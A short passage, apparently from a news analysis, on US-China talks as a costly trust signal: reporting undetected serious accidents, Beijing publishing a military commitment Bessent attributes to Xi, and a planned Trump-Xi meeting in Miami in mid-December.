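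The talks give each government a way to do something more convincing later. If Washington used the channel to report a serious accident that China had not detected, it would expose a weakness to its main rival and receive nothing in return. An expansionist government would be much less willing to do that. Beijing has an easier option, which is to publish the military commitment that Bessent says Xi has already made. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
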